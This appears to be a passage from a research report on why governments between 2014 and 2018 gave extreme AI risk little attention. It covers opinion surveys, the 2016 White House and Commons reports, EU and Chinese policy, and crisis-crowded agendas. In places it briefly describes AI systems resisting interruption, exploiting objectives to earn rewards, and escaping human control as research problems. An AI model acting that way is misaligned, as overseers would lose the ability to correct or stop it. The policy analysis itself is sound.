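The 2017 round included questions about AI by name, and nearly 30,000 people in 28 countries took part. Innovators Magazine reported that 68 per cent thought robots and AI were good for society. Zhang and Dafoe note that 88 per cent also agreed that robots and AI "require careful management", while only 7 per cent disagreed. The 88 per cent figure is weak evidence of a strong demand for regulation, because the statement is easy to accept. It doesn't specify a danger or who should do the managing, so people worried about faulty machines could agree with it as readily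 as people worried about the risks Bostrom described.

Zhang and Dafoe later put the statement to Americans, and 82 per cent agreed. Each respondent saw a version about AI, robots or both, and the answers barely differed. The summary of the European Commission's *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (2017) gives more detail on what Europeans wanted. They saw digitisation and automation mainly as an opportunity, and wanted public policy to accompany the changes, particularly in employment, privacy and personal health.

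### AI among other dangers in an American survey

The most direct comparison of AI with other dangers is a survey from the end of the period. YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults for Zhang and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, between 6 and 14 June 2018, a few weeks after the GDPR began to apply. Zhang and Dafoe took 15 global risks from the World Economic Forum's 2018 report and simplified the descriptions. Unlike the Forum's list, theirs had a separate entry for AI.

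Each person judged five of the 15 risks, chosen at random, so 573 people gave a view on AI. They estimated how likely each risk was to occur within ten years and rated the harm it would do on a scale where 2 meant moderate, 3 severe, and 4 was the maximum. The averages for ten of the risks below come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

| Risk | Likelihood within ten years | Harm (out of 4) |
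|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather | 65% | 2.73 |
| Conflict between major countries | 60% | 2.68 |
| Terrorist attacks | 60% | 2.62 |
| Global recession | 56% | 2.61 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

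AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely of the 15 risks, and respondents rated only climate change less harmful. The ranking is more informative than the percentages because, taken literally, the percentages imply that about eight of the 15 disasters, each affecting at least a tenth of the world's population, would happen within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that many respondents just chose options near the middle of the scale.

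Politicians may find it easier to neglect an issue that the public ranks low, but they don't have to. Americans gave climate change the lowest score for harm in this survey, yet their government had helped negotiate the Paris climate agreement in 2015.

Zhang and Dafoe suggest two explanations for AI's low ranking. The average American may not have thought AI very dangerous, or may have expected the danger to be more than ten years away. To support the second explanation, they cite another part of the survey, which asked how machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human would affect humanity. Twelve per cent chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction, and another 22 per cent chose "on balance bad". About 26 per cent expected a good or extremely good result.

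The second reading is hard to reconcile with the median respondent's estimate of a 54 per cent chance of such machines by 2028. People who held both views would have had to believe that the machines would arrive within ten years and do their damage afterwards. That is possible, but it's at least as likely that many had never thought about the matter and answered each question separately. The 12 per cent are still a sizeable minority, so the idea of extinction did not strike everyone as absurd. But the survey had suggested the idea to them, and people need much less conviction to tick an answer than to change their vote over it.

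### Privacy at the head of the worries about AI

In the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe described 13 problems that AI might cause and asked how likely each was to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. They also asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage each problem carefully. Each respondent again saw five of the 13.

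AI-assisted surveillance and digital manipulation (the use of AI to spread fake or harmful content) had the highest likelihood, at 69 per cent, followed by data privacy at 67 per cent and cyberattacks at 66 per cent. Data privacy also had the highest importance score, 2.62. Job losses were in the middle, with a likelihood of 62 per cent and an importance score of 2.50. The failure of a critical AI system had the lowest importance score, 2.47, and a likelihood of 55 per cent.

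The description of that last problem included accidents that might kill a tenth or more of humanity, so it is strange that people rated it less important than biased hiring software, which scored 2.54. Zhang and Dafoe think people rated the catastrophe lower because they found it improbable. But all 13 problems scored between 2.47 and 2.62, so Americans thought nearly everything on the list deserved attention, and privacy led by a narrow margin. The problems differed more in how likely people thought they were.

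Recent news probably made people more concerned about privacy. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media were widely covering data privacy, surveillance, cyberattacks and digital manipulation at the time. Three months before the survey, newspapers had revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Respondents trusted Facebook less than any other organisation on the survey's list to develop AI, and more than four in ten had no confidence in it at all.

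Many respondents also failed to recognise AI in the services they used. Among those asked which of ten technologies used AI, 63 per cent picked virtual assistants such as Siri and 56 per cent picked driverless cars. Most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate, recommendations on Netflix and Amazon, or the Facebook feature that identified people in photographs, all of which used AI or machine learning. Some of this was carelessness, since only 68 per cent of the people asked about "robotics" picked industrial robots. But someone uneasy about Facebook recognising her face would probably have told a pollster, or her member of Congress, that she was worried about privacy rather than AI.

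### News coverage and voters' priorities

The public was unfamiliar with AI despite plenty of press coverage. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of New York Times articles in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and had been more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the thirty years. Worries about losing control of AI, about ethics and about jobs had all grown in recent years. A regular reader of the paper would have seen the warnings of Musk and Hawking among a larger number of hopeful stories.

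The World Economic Forum's 2017 report found that the number of news stories about dilemmas in governing new technologies had doubled between 2013 and 2016. The count covered more than AI, and a doubling from a low base can still leave a subject obscure.

Bowser, Sloan and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for policymakers from the Wilson Center in Washington, that press coverage of AI had risen since 2009. They complained that the media still exaggerated what AI could do in the near term, and they thought policymakers, as outsiders to the field, were prone to the same mistake. Officials who had read several exaggerated stories about AI had some reason to discount even the sober ones that followed.

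The coverage seems to have had little effect on what voters wanted from politicians. People could believe that a great change was coming and still vote on wages, terrorism or immigration. A Pew poll cited by Bowser and colleagues found that 65 per cent of Americans expected that within 50 years robots or computers would do much of the work then done by humans. But in a 2018 poll cited by Zhang and Dafoe, only 19 per cent of people earning under $50,000 a year, and 8 per cent of those earning over $100,000, thought they were likely to lose their own job to automation.

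People who wanted AI managed were not looking mainly to government to do it. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 41 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 26 per cent for the US federal government. In another poll from 2018, half of Americans did not know, or would not say, who should decide how AI systems are designed and used. A member of Congress could have found that a large majority wanted AI managed carefully, but that not many voters expected her to do it.

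AI did not divide voters along lines that parties could use. In Pew's 2017 survey, 86 per cent of American liberals called climate change a major threat, against 31 per cent of conservatives, while 14 per cent of liberals and 60 per cent of conservatives said the same of refugees. A candidate could win support by taking a side on either issue. In 2018, Democrats were somewhat more supportive of developing AI than Republicans, but once Zhang and Dafoe controlled for age, income and other characteristics, programming experience made more difference to a person's view than party did.

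## The view that governments did attend to AI, but to other questions about it

Voters put little pressure on politicians over AI, but governments still did a good deal of work on it between 2014 and mid-2018. Diplomats discussed autonomous weapons, White House economists studied job losses, the European Parliament asked for rules on who should pay when a robot injures someone, and China's government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. On this view, it is an overstatement to say that governments neglected AI. Officials took up the parts of it that resembled problems they already handled, and left extreme AI risk for later.

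### Rules that already applied to AI

Some of this work did not carry AI's name. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that governments were already governing AI through a patchwork of laws and spending, which they called "de facto" AI policy. Miles Brundage was a doctoral student in science policy at Arizona State University, and Joanna Bryson was a computer scientist at the University of Bath. They were answering people who thought it too early for any AI policy, among them Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They replied that billions of people already used AI in search engines and satellite navigation, and that policy includes research grants and technical standards as well as restrictions. They sorted existing policy into three groups:

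- Direct AI policy governs or funds AI-based technologies themselves. It included military research grants, state laws on testing driverless cars, and the Pentagon's position on autonomous weapons. Brundage and Bryson often counted rules on privacy and personal data here too, because modern AI draws so heavily on large datasets.
- Indirect AI policy has another purpose but affects how AI develops. Patent law, liability law and tax credits for research are examples. So is the minimum wage, which changes how much a company gains by replacing workers with machines.
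- AI-relevant policy has little effect on AI, but officials would make it better if they knew where AI was heading. Schools, health care and city planning belong here.

This is a good argument against the claim that AI was ungoverned, but weaker evidence that anyone in government was thinking about AI. A legislature that raises the minimum wage can make indirect AI policy without considering AI. Brundage and Bryson also complained that officials were still largely running education as if nothing would change in the next 15 to 20 years.

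Brundage and Bryson also found no substantial effort to improve the US government's ability to govern AI. When Toyota drivers reported that their cars were accelerating unintentionally, the Department of Transportation had to bring in NASA to help investigate the control systems. They wanted a federal commission on AI and robotics, and they wanted officials to study possible futures, including one in which AI competes with human intelligence across most kinds of mental work.

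### Weapons talks and a proposal from Japan

The earliest international discussions of AI were the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which opened in Geneva in May 2014 and resumed in 2015 and 2016. Delegates asked whether such a weapon could comply with the laws of war, how much control a human operator should keep, and who would be responsible for an unlawful killing.

Some governments attended to argue that no new rules were needed. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), Britain told the other states in November 2015 that it was not convinced of the value of further guidelines or legislation, because humanitarian law already covered all weapons. In December 2016 the states agreed to set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in November 2017, but they did not agree that it should draft a treaty.

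The Geneva talks concerned a loss of human control that commanders would choose, by letting a machine decide whether to fire. Diplomats who specialised in landmines and incendiary weapons had no particular reason to take up the unintended loss of control that worried Bostrom.

Control came up in a more general form seven weeks after AlphaGo's match, when the G7 countries' information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29–30 April 2016. The Japanese minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed eight voluntary principles for people who develop AI, including transparency, safety, privacy and "controllability". The other ministers agreed to continue the discussion with the help of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The meeting dealt mostly with internet access, the flow of data across borders and cybersecurity.

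### The White House in 2016

The fullest government treatment of extreme AI risk came from the Obama administration. In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced four public workshops on AI and a report to follow. The announcement cited possible uses in health care, education and transport, and risks including job losses and the difficulty of predicting and controlling AI, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016). The Kurzweil Library's *White House to study benefits and risks of AI* (2016) lists the first workshop, on 24 May, as being about law and governance and the second, on 7 June, about AI for social good.

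Many speakers at these two events, particularly the first, wanted officials to put short-term concerns ahead of AGI. The Future of Life Institute reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle, opened by arguing that there would be plenty of time to deal with AGI later. A workshop at the end of June was devoted to safety and control.

The White House also asked the public for comments and received 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprinted extracts from several of them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian organisation that works on extreme AI risk.) Bostrom's institute at Oxford sent in four research topics that it considered ready for funding:

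- how to keep a system behaving as intended when people can check its work only occasionally;
- how to build a system that has no incentive to resist when people interrupt it;
- how to stop a system from taking its objective too literally, for example by causing problems so that it can earn rewards for solving them;
- how a system could work out what people want without their telling it directly.

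The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology. Officials therefore had the case for extreme AI risk from its best-known advocate, a research programme, and the opposite view from the country's main business lobby.

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, published the conclusions on 12 October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Wilson Center counts the report and its companion research plan as the first American policy guidance specifically on AI. The report's main text runs to 39 pages and covers driverless cars and drones, federal research, the workforce, fairness, safety, cybersecurity and weapons. General AI gets about a page near the beginning and comes up again in a section on monitoring progress.

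The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It described how a machine might design better machines until people lost control and perhaps died out, but concluded that such long-term worries "should have little impact on current policy".

The council argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. In both cases, it said, the best preparation was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and to fund research on longer-term problems. If that is right, a government doesn't have to decide between Bostrom and his critics. But the council asserted that the policies would be the same and did not compare them. A government that took the fears seriously might, for example, spend far more on research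 into controlling AI or seek international agreement early.

MIRI nevertheless called the result "very promising", which suggests that people who worked on extreme AI risk had expected less. It had some reason to be pleased, because a new subcommittee, with members from 20 departments and agencies including the CIA and the National Security Agency, was to watch for important milestones in AI. Researchers had suggested to the White House possible signs that general AI was approaching, such as a robot as good as a person at the full range of housework, or a single method that could do what had previously needed several.

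Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that officials had recommended only weak transparency measures because they did not grasp how great AI's effects would be.

President Obama discussed the question in an interview with Wired that autumn. According to MIRI, he thought general AI was a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term dangers. He said he had spoken to people like Musk, and he thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general AI was coming, so that a later generation could deal with it. At least one head of government had therefore heard the warning, considered it and decided it could wait, though he said so in the last months of his presidency.

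### Jobs and the automation debate

Job losses from automation drew attention from more powerful parts of government than extreme AI risk did. Much of the debate started from Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation. By "high risk" they meant a probability above 70 per cent, perhaps within a decade or two. They asked AI researchers to judge whether machines could do the work of 70 occupations, then used the answers to train a program that rated 702 occupations by how far each required things machines did badly, such as original thinking, persuasion and work in cramped spaces.

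The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited an estimate that 35 per cent of British jobs were at high risk of automation over 10 to 20 years. The Bank of England suggested that up to 15 million jobs could be at risk. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that nearly 2.2 million jobs in wholesale and retail were vulnerable, or 59 per cent of that workforce, and told the committee that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times more vulnerable than those paying £100,000 or more. A member of parliament could have used these figures to estimate the effect on her own constituency, which nobody could do for extreme AI risk.

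The figures measured what machines might be able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs. Deloitte's Angus Knowles-Cutler told the committee that Frey and Osborne had left out public resistance, the difficulty of installing new systems, and the possibility that a worker would be cheaper than a machine. The 2016 study that produced the 9 per cent figure used workers' own descriptions of their work, and found that many people in threatened occupations also had tasks that were hard to automate. Others expected new jobs to replace the old ones, as had happened after earlier inventions. Osborne, who gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 28 June (*Oral evidence*, 2016), worried that the new jobs might pay less.

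Staff from five White House offices, including the president's economic advisers and the budget office, contributed to *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). According to the White House, the report concluded that aggressive policy action would be needed to help Americans who lost out. The October report had already warned that automation would hit low-paid jobs hardest and might widen the wage gap between more and less educated workers, and had proposed retraining. Both the problem and the remedy were familiar, and several departments could claim a part in the response.

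Even this attention was vulnerable to a change of administration. The economic report appeared on 20 December, a month before the administration left office. In March 2017 the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and not on his radar.

The British government had shown little interest even when its own experts raised the matter. In 2014 a public body that advised it on skills reported on how automation might change work by 2030. The government did not formally reply to such reports, and the Commons committee found no sign that ministers had engaged with this one. In July 2016 the government announced that the body would close.

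### Questions in the Commons and in Congress

The Commons committee began its inquiry in March 2016 because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It received 67 written submissions and asked about jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues.

Extreme AI risk came up in the first question of the first hearing, on 24 May. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that Nicola Blackwood, the committee's Conservative chair, quoted Musk's remark about summoning the demon and asked how far AI had really come. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society, answered that Facebook and smartphones already used AI, but that anything like the machines in films was "an extremely long way away". Blackwood then asked whether machines would replace people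 or remain tools for raising productivity.

Later in the session the Labour member Jim Dowd asked whether the public feared that scientists were creating something they might be unable to control. Philip Nelson, who chaired the body representing Britain's research councils, called such fears understandable and said that driverless cars on trial in California had fewer accidents than ordinary ones. Dowd then asked how anyone could ensure that a learning system was learning what its designers intended, and Jennings admitted that scientists did not yet know how to guarantee this in general. That problem is close to the one Russell had described, but the witnesses treated it as a question of testing and standards.

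The committee's report appeared on 12 October, the same day as the White House's. It has one paragraph on general AI, which quotes a warning by Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The committee drew no conclusion from this. It also mentioned research at DeepMind and Oxford on a "kill switch", code that lets people interrupt a system without the system learning to prevent the interruption. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, introduced the report by contrasting the narrow machines of the day with the robots of Star Wars, according to Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

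The committee's main recommendation was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Four organisations concerned with extreme AI risk, including Bostrom's institute and CSER, had jointly suggested something similar. Their model was Mary Warnock's inquiry in the 1980s, which had settled the ethics of test-tube fertilisation in Britain before the practice became common. The think tank Nesta also wanted such a body. The recommendation was thus close to what supporters of action on extreme AI risk wanted, but the committee expected the commission to deal mainly with transparency, bias, accountability and privacy. The committee also thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field. The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017). It did not create the commission, but later that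 year it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

The US Senate held a general hearing on AI on 30 November 2016, seven weeks after the two reports. Ted Cruz chaired it, and OpenAI was among the witnesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the hearing as a broad overview of the state of AI. It was apparently the first in Congress devoted to AI as a whole, since earlier hearings that year, such as one in May on robots and automation, had touched on only parts of the subject.

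Sources disagree about when members of Congress formed their AI caucus, an informal group. The Congressional Research Service gives 2015, while other accounts give May 2017, when Representatives John Delaney and Pete Olson announced it. They may have relaunched a caucus that already existed in name. The only activity the service describes took place in the Congress that began in January 2017, so even the earlier date would be weak evidence that legislators were working on AI much in 2015.

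The main headings in the same two-page briefing are research, the workforce and coordination between agencies, the issues Congress's own researchers thought members needed to decide. The briefing mentions general AI only in passing, and notes that most analysts did not expect it for decades.

In December 2017 another Senate subcommittee discussed AI. Its chairman, Roger Wicker, began with commercial uses and American leadership, then listed data quality, bias, privacy, cybersecurity, jobs and human oversight as issues to address. Brian Schatz, the senior Democrat, found it "hard to believe" that there was no federal AI policy, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). He planned a bill to create a commission to help coordinate the 16 or more agencies already governing the use of AI.

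Schatz's remarks fit poorly with the view that governments were attending to AI. Brundage and Bryson would have counted the work of those agencies as policy, and Schatz accepted that many existing laws worked well enough. But he did not think scattered rules amounted to a policy, and he still thought so 14 months after the White House published its report.

### From liability to national advantage, 2017 and 2018

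The European Parliament had started earlier than most, when its legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015, the month of the open letter. On 16 February 2017 the full Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for new laws on robotics. Members mostly wanted to know who would be liable when a robot caused damage that nobody could trace to a human mistake. They suggested compulsory insurance and a European agency for robotics. They also asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, an idea that got most of the press attention.

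European legislators saw the argument about extreme AI risk but cut most of it from their final text. The committee's draft of May 2016 warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and, if people did not prepare, endanger their control over their own future and even the survival of the species. In the final version, the Parliament said only that AI might surpass human intellect in the long term.

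China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its national AI plan in July 2017. The plan aimed to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). It also called for laws, ethical standards and supervision of safety, and mentioned risks to employment, privacy and social stability, but its targets were for growth. Two months later President Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

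France and Britain followed in early 2018. In March the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered a report on AI to the French government, and President Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money over his term. In January Theresa May promoted Britain as a leader in safe and ethical AI in her speech at Davos, and in April her government announced an AI programme worth about £1 billion, part of it from companies. Both countries' plans covered ethics, mostly in connection with data, bias and public trust. Research, skills and investment received most of the money, and extreme AI risk was not a priority for either government.

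### Who paid attention, and when

Most of the people doing this work had little power to set a government's priorities. The Commons committee could only make recommendations, the European Parliament could ask for a law but not propose one, and the White House report came from science advisers with no authority over Congress. Heads of government spoke about AI mainly in 2017 and 2018 and, except in Obama's interview, mostly treated it as a contest for investment and influence. Their growing interest in AI therefore brought little additional attention to extreme AI risk.

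Nearly everything governments did specifically on AI also dates from 2016 or later. Before AlphaGo's match there were the Geneva talks, the European working group, research funding and some industrial policy. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service. Britain named robotics one of its "eight great technologies" in 2013, and in March 2015 ministers promised a council to lead the field, but the Commons committee found in 2016 that they had still not set it up. Such spending and slogans show interest in what AI could do for the economy, but they are little evidence of concern about its dangers, near or distant, when Hawking, Musk and the signatories of the open letter were speaking out.

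## The view that more urgent crises took leaders' attention

Heads of government hardly spoke about AI in 2015, and a common explanation is that they were busy with emergencies. A president or prime minister can work seriously on only a few problems at a time, and those that are killing people, have a deadline or anger voters come first. Extreme AI risk had killed nobody, had no deadline and had no organised voters behind it, so leaders put it off. On this view, they would have done so even if they had all thought Bostrom was probably right. The explanation therefore appeals to people who doubt that leaders were ignorant or careless.

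### Research on the limits of political attention

Political scientists have tested parts of this argument. *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, a work in the tradition of Baumgartner and Jones, starts from the observation that governments, like people, have limited attention. A government can handle hundreds of issues at once because each ministry looks after its own, but the leaders at the top take up issues more or less one at a time.

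Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government on the Diversity of Executive Agendas*, studied the yearly speeches in which the governments of Britain, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States have announced their priorities since the Second World War. They measured how widely each speech spread attention across subjects, and found that when leaders gave more attention to core functions (the economy, defence, foreign affairs and the running of government itself), they concentrated on fewer subjects overall. They mention, as examples, that American leaders paid less attention to the environment and civil liberties after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the financial crisis of 2008 had a similar effect on health care and the environment in Europe. AI was outside this core in 2015, and Jennings and colleagues regard such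 subjects as ones that a government can choose to take up when it has room.

The same thing happens in the European Council, where the heads of EU governments meet. *Policy punctuations and issue diversity on the European Council agenda* (Carammia, 2012) found that the leaders took on a wider range of subjects over the decades but narrowed their agenda at certain moments, because they could handle only a limited number of issues at once and had to respond to events. According to *Analysis of Agenda Setting in the European Council, 2009–2014* (Alexandrova), the leaders concentrated on the economy, foreign policy, and business and finance at the 35 meetings held in those years.

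Alexandrova's *The clout of external focusing events in the European Council* (2015) also examined what gets a crisis abroad onto the leaders' agenda. Her database covered 4,725 natural disasters, conflicts and terrorist attacks outside the EU up to 2012. The leaders discussed 97 of them, about 2 per cent. They discussed about 7 per cent of the violent events but only 0.5 per cent of the natural disasters. The events they discussed had killed about 9,600 people on average, compared with about 1,100 across the whole database. Of the events discussed, 44 per cent were in neighbouring countries, compared with 8 per cent of all events in the database.

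If leaders ignored nearly all disasters that had already happened, it is unsurprising that they also ignored a hypothetical one. But Alexandrova's results are weaker evidence that one problem takes attention from another. When she analysed violent events and natural disasters together, leaders were less likely to discuss any particular crisis in years with more potential crises. When she analysed each group separately, the number of crises in the year made no clear difference. Only about a tenth of the text in the leaders' written conclusions concerned such events. The conclusions are an imperfect record of how leaders spend their time, since officials draft much of the text beforehand, but they suggest that ordinary business continues during emergencies.

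### What European leaders discussed in 2015

The view that leaders were too busy with crises to consider AI is most plausible for 2015. Gunmen attacked the offices of the French magazine Charlie Hebdo on 7 January, days before the open letter on AI became public. The European Council met eight times that year.

| Meeting in 2015 | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Terrorism, the eurozone, the ceasefire in Ukraine, Greek debt |
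| 19–20 March | Energy, Russia and Ukraine, Libya |
| 23 April | Migration only |
| 25–26 June | Greek debt, migration, the British referendum, digital policy |
| 23 September | Migration only |
| 15 October | Migration, with little time for the British referendum and the eurozone |
| 12 November | Migration only |
| 17–18 December | Migration, terrorism, the British referendum, energy, Syria, Libya |

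*Outcome of the informal European Council meeting of 12 February 2015* (Vanden Broucke, Tenhunen and colleagues, 2015) records that, in a single day, the leaders issued a statement on terrorism, discussed eurozone economic policy, reviewed the Ukrainian peace talks with President Petro Poroshenko, and heard a report on Greece.

European leaders then turned most of their attention to refugees. All six European Council meetings from April 2015 onwards dealt with migration, and three dealt with nothing else, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Number of European Council meetings in 2015 dealing with migration* (2016). The European Policy Centre's *Post-Summit Briefing 2015-06-29* (2015) says that Greece "heavily dominated" the June meeting. Four days after that meeting, Greece missed a payment to the International Monetary Fund. In November, terrorists killed 130 people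 in Paris. The Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2016), which had chaired most meetings of EU ministers in the second half of the year, reported that the attacks had moved security to the front of the European agenda. The European Council's *Conclusions* (2015) from December cover migration first and terrorism second.

The October meeting is the most direct evidence that one issue took time from others. The leaders had been expected to spend much of it on the British referendum and the future of the eurozone, but according to the European Policy Centre's *Post Summit Analysis* (2015), they talked almost entirely about refugees. Since even subjects with government backing could be displaced, a subject that no government was promoting had little chance of being discussed.

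Anghel, Bacian and colleagues (2016) concluded in *The European Council in 2015* that the leaders had mainly managed crises, although the European Council's main task is to set long-term strategy. They also noted that the migration crisis had led to more meetings. The leaders could therefore make some more time for summits, but they used the extraordinary meetings to deal with the emergency that had prompted them.

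Some of what the leaders discussed was not an emergency. The British referendum on EU membership arose from domestic politics. David Cameron, the British prime minister, had promised it in 2013 under pressure from members of his own party and from a rival party that wanted to leave the EU. In November 2015 he set out four areas where he wanted reforms, and the other leaders agreed to find solutions by February, as European Sources Online's *Meeting* reports.

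Even in June, with Greece close to default, the leaders discussed digital policy, including the data protection package, whose main part was the GDPR, and the extra charges for using a mobile phone abroad, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Outcome of the 25-26 June European Council* (2015). EU negotiators agreed on 30 June to end those charges within two years. The charges were hardly more urgent than AI, but officials had a proposal ready to end them, and millions of voters were paying them on holiday. A shortage of time can explain why leaders gave digital policy so little attention, but not why that attention went to privacy and phone bills.

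President Obama was under less pressure from Greek debt and refugees, but he did not mention AI in his State of the Union address on 20 January 2015 either. He did address privacy, asking Congress for laws against cyberattacks and identity theft. He also discussed climate change, a slow-moving danger that he called the greatest threat to future generations.

The timing of later interest in AI also counts against this view. Attention to AI grew in 2016, when terrorists attacked Brussels and Nice, Britain voted to leave the EU, and part of the Turkish army attempted a coup. If crises had been the main obstacle, attention should have grown once they eased. Crises probably affected heads of government more than the legislators and science advisers who did most of that year's work on AI, but these legislators and advisers had shown little interest in AI in calmer years too.

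### Elections and the 2016 American campaign

Even leaders who had time to work on extreme AI risk had little to gain from it, because voters do not see the disasters that politicians prevent. In a 2009 study of American spending on natural disasters, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Floods and hurricanes are familiar and return every few years, so politicians could expect even less reward for preparing for an AI disaster, which had never happened.

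Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate for president in 2016, described leaving AI risk out of her campaign in her 2017 memoir, *What Happened*. She recalled the warnings of Musk, Hawking, Gates and OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, and wrote that she had come home more alarmed from every campaign trip to Silicon Valley. Her staff "lived in fear" that she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at a public meeting in Iowa, the first state to vote on the parties' nominees, and she added, "Maybe I should have."

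Clinton did not explain in this passage what worried her staff. They presumably thought she would sound eccentric, or out of touch with people who wanted to hear about wages and health care. Nothing in the passage suggests that other crises had taken up her time, so it is better evidence that leaders feared losing votes than that they were too busy with other crises. Clinton published this recollection after she lost, and hindsight may have coloured it. One of the warnings she quotes, Musk's description of AI as the greatest risk facing civilisation, dates from July 2017, after the election.

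While promoting her book, Hillary Clinton told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that AI "is not our friend", according to Business Insider's *Artificial intelligence is not our friend*. Tracy's *Hillary Clinton says the U.S. isn't ready for the impact of AI* reports that she called the United States "totally unprepared" for AI, but the two dangers she named were lost jobs and surveillance. She put these nearer harms first even though she was no longer seeking votes.

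In his October 2016 essay *Does Trump's Rise Mean Liberalism's End?*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari complained that AI and biotechnology were "hardly a blip" in the presidential race (Harari, 2016). He noted that Clinton and Donald Trump talked a great deal about lost jobs in their first debate, but neither addressed how automation might affect employment, and the main reference to disruptive technology concerned Clinton's e-mails.

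One debate is a small sample, and moderators choose most of the questions. But automation threatened familiar jobs, so it should have been much easier to campaign on than extreme AI risk. Harari thought that voters could not see or confront the engineers and entrepreneurs whose decisions were changing their lives, so they turned against institutions they could see, such as the EU or the American establishment. Trump blamed Mexico and China for lost factory jobs and proposed tariffs as a remedy, while a candidate who blamed robots would have had no opponent or remedy to offer voters.

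Climate change received little attention in the same campaign. Moderators asked no direct question about it in any of the three presidential debates, less than a year after governments agreed to a major climate treaty.

### Why climate change got a summit

The Paris Agreement is the main evidence against the view that urgent problems push out slow ones. About 150 heads of state and government came to Paris for the opening of the UN climate conference on 30 November 2015, 17 days after the terrorist attacks there, while France was under a state of emergency. On 12 December their negotiators agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C. The worst effects of climate change also lay decades ahead and were expensive to prevent, so leaders who attended only to emergencies would have neglected climate change too.

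The crisis explanation can partly account for this. EU leaders had agreed their main climate target in October 2014, before the worst of the crises, and could leave much of the remaining work to ministers and diplomats. But someone had to persuade them to adopt a target, and the differences between climate change and AI in 2015 suggest why they could be persuaded.

| | Climate change in 2015 | Extreme AI risk in 2015 |
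|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Scientists were at least 95 per cent confident that people had caused most of the warming since the 1950s | Researchers disagreed about whether and when the danger would arise |
| Official assessment body | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988 | None |
| Measured harm | About 0.85°C of warming from 1880 to 2012, with rising seas and melting ice | None |
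| Existing treaties | A framework convention of 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 | None, though states were discussing autonomous weapons |
| Organised campaigners | Large environmental groups, threatened island states, and a march of more than 300,000 people in New York in 2014 | A few small institutes and some famous individuals |
| Available remedies | Carbon prices, efficiency standards, renewable energy and national targets for emissions | Mainly research, with no agreed limit to negotiate |

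Climate change was ahead on every point in the table, so the table alone cannot show which differences mattered. The issue's earlier political history helps narrow them down, because governments took it up before it had all of these advantages.

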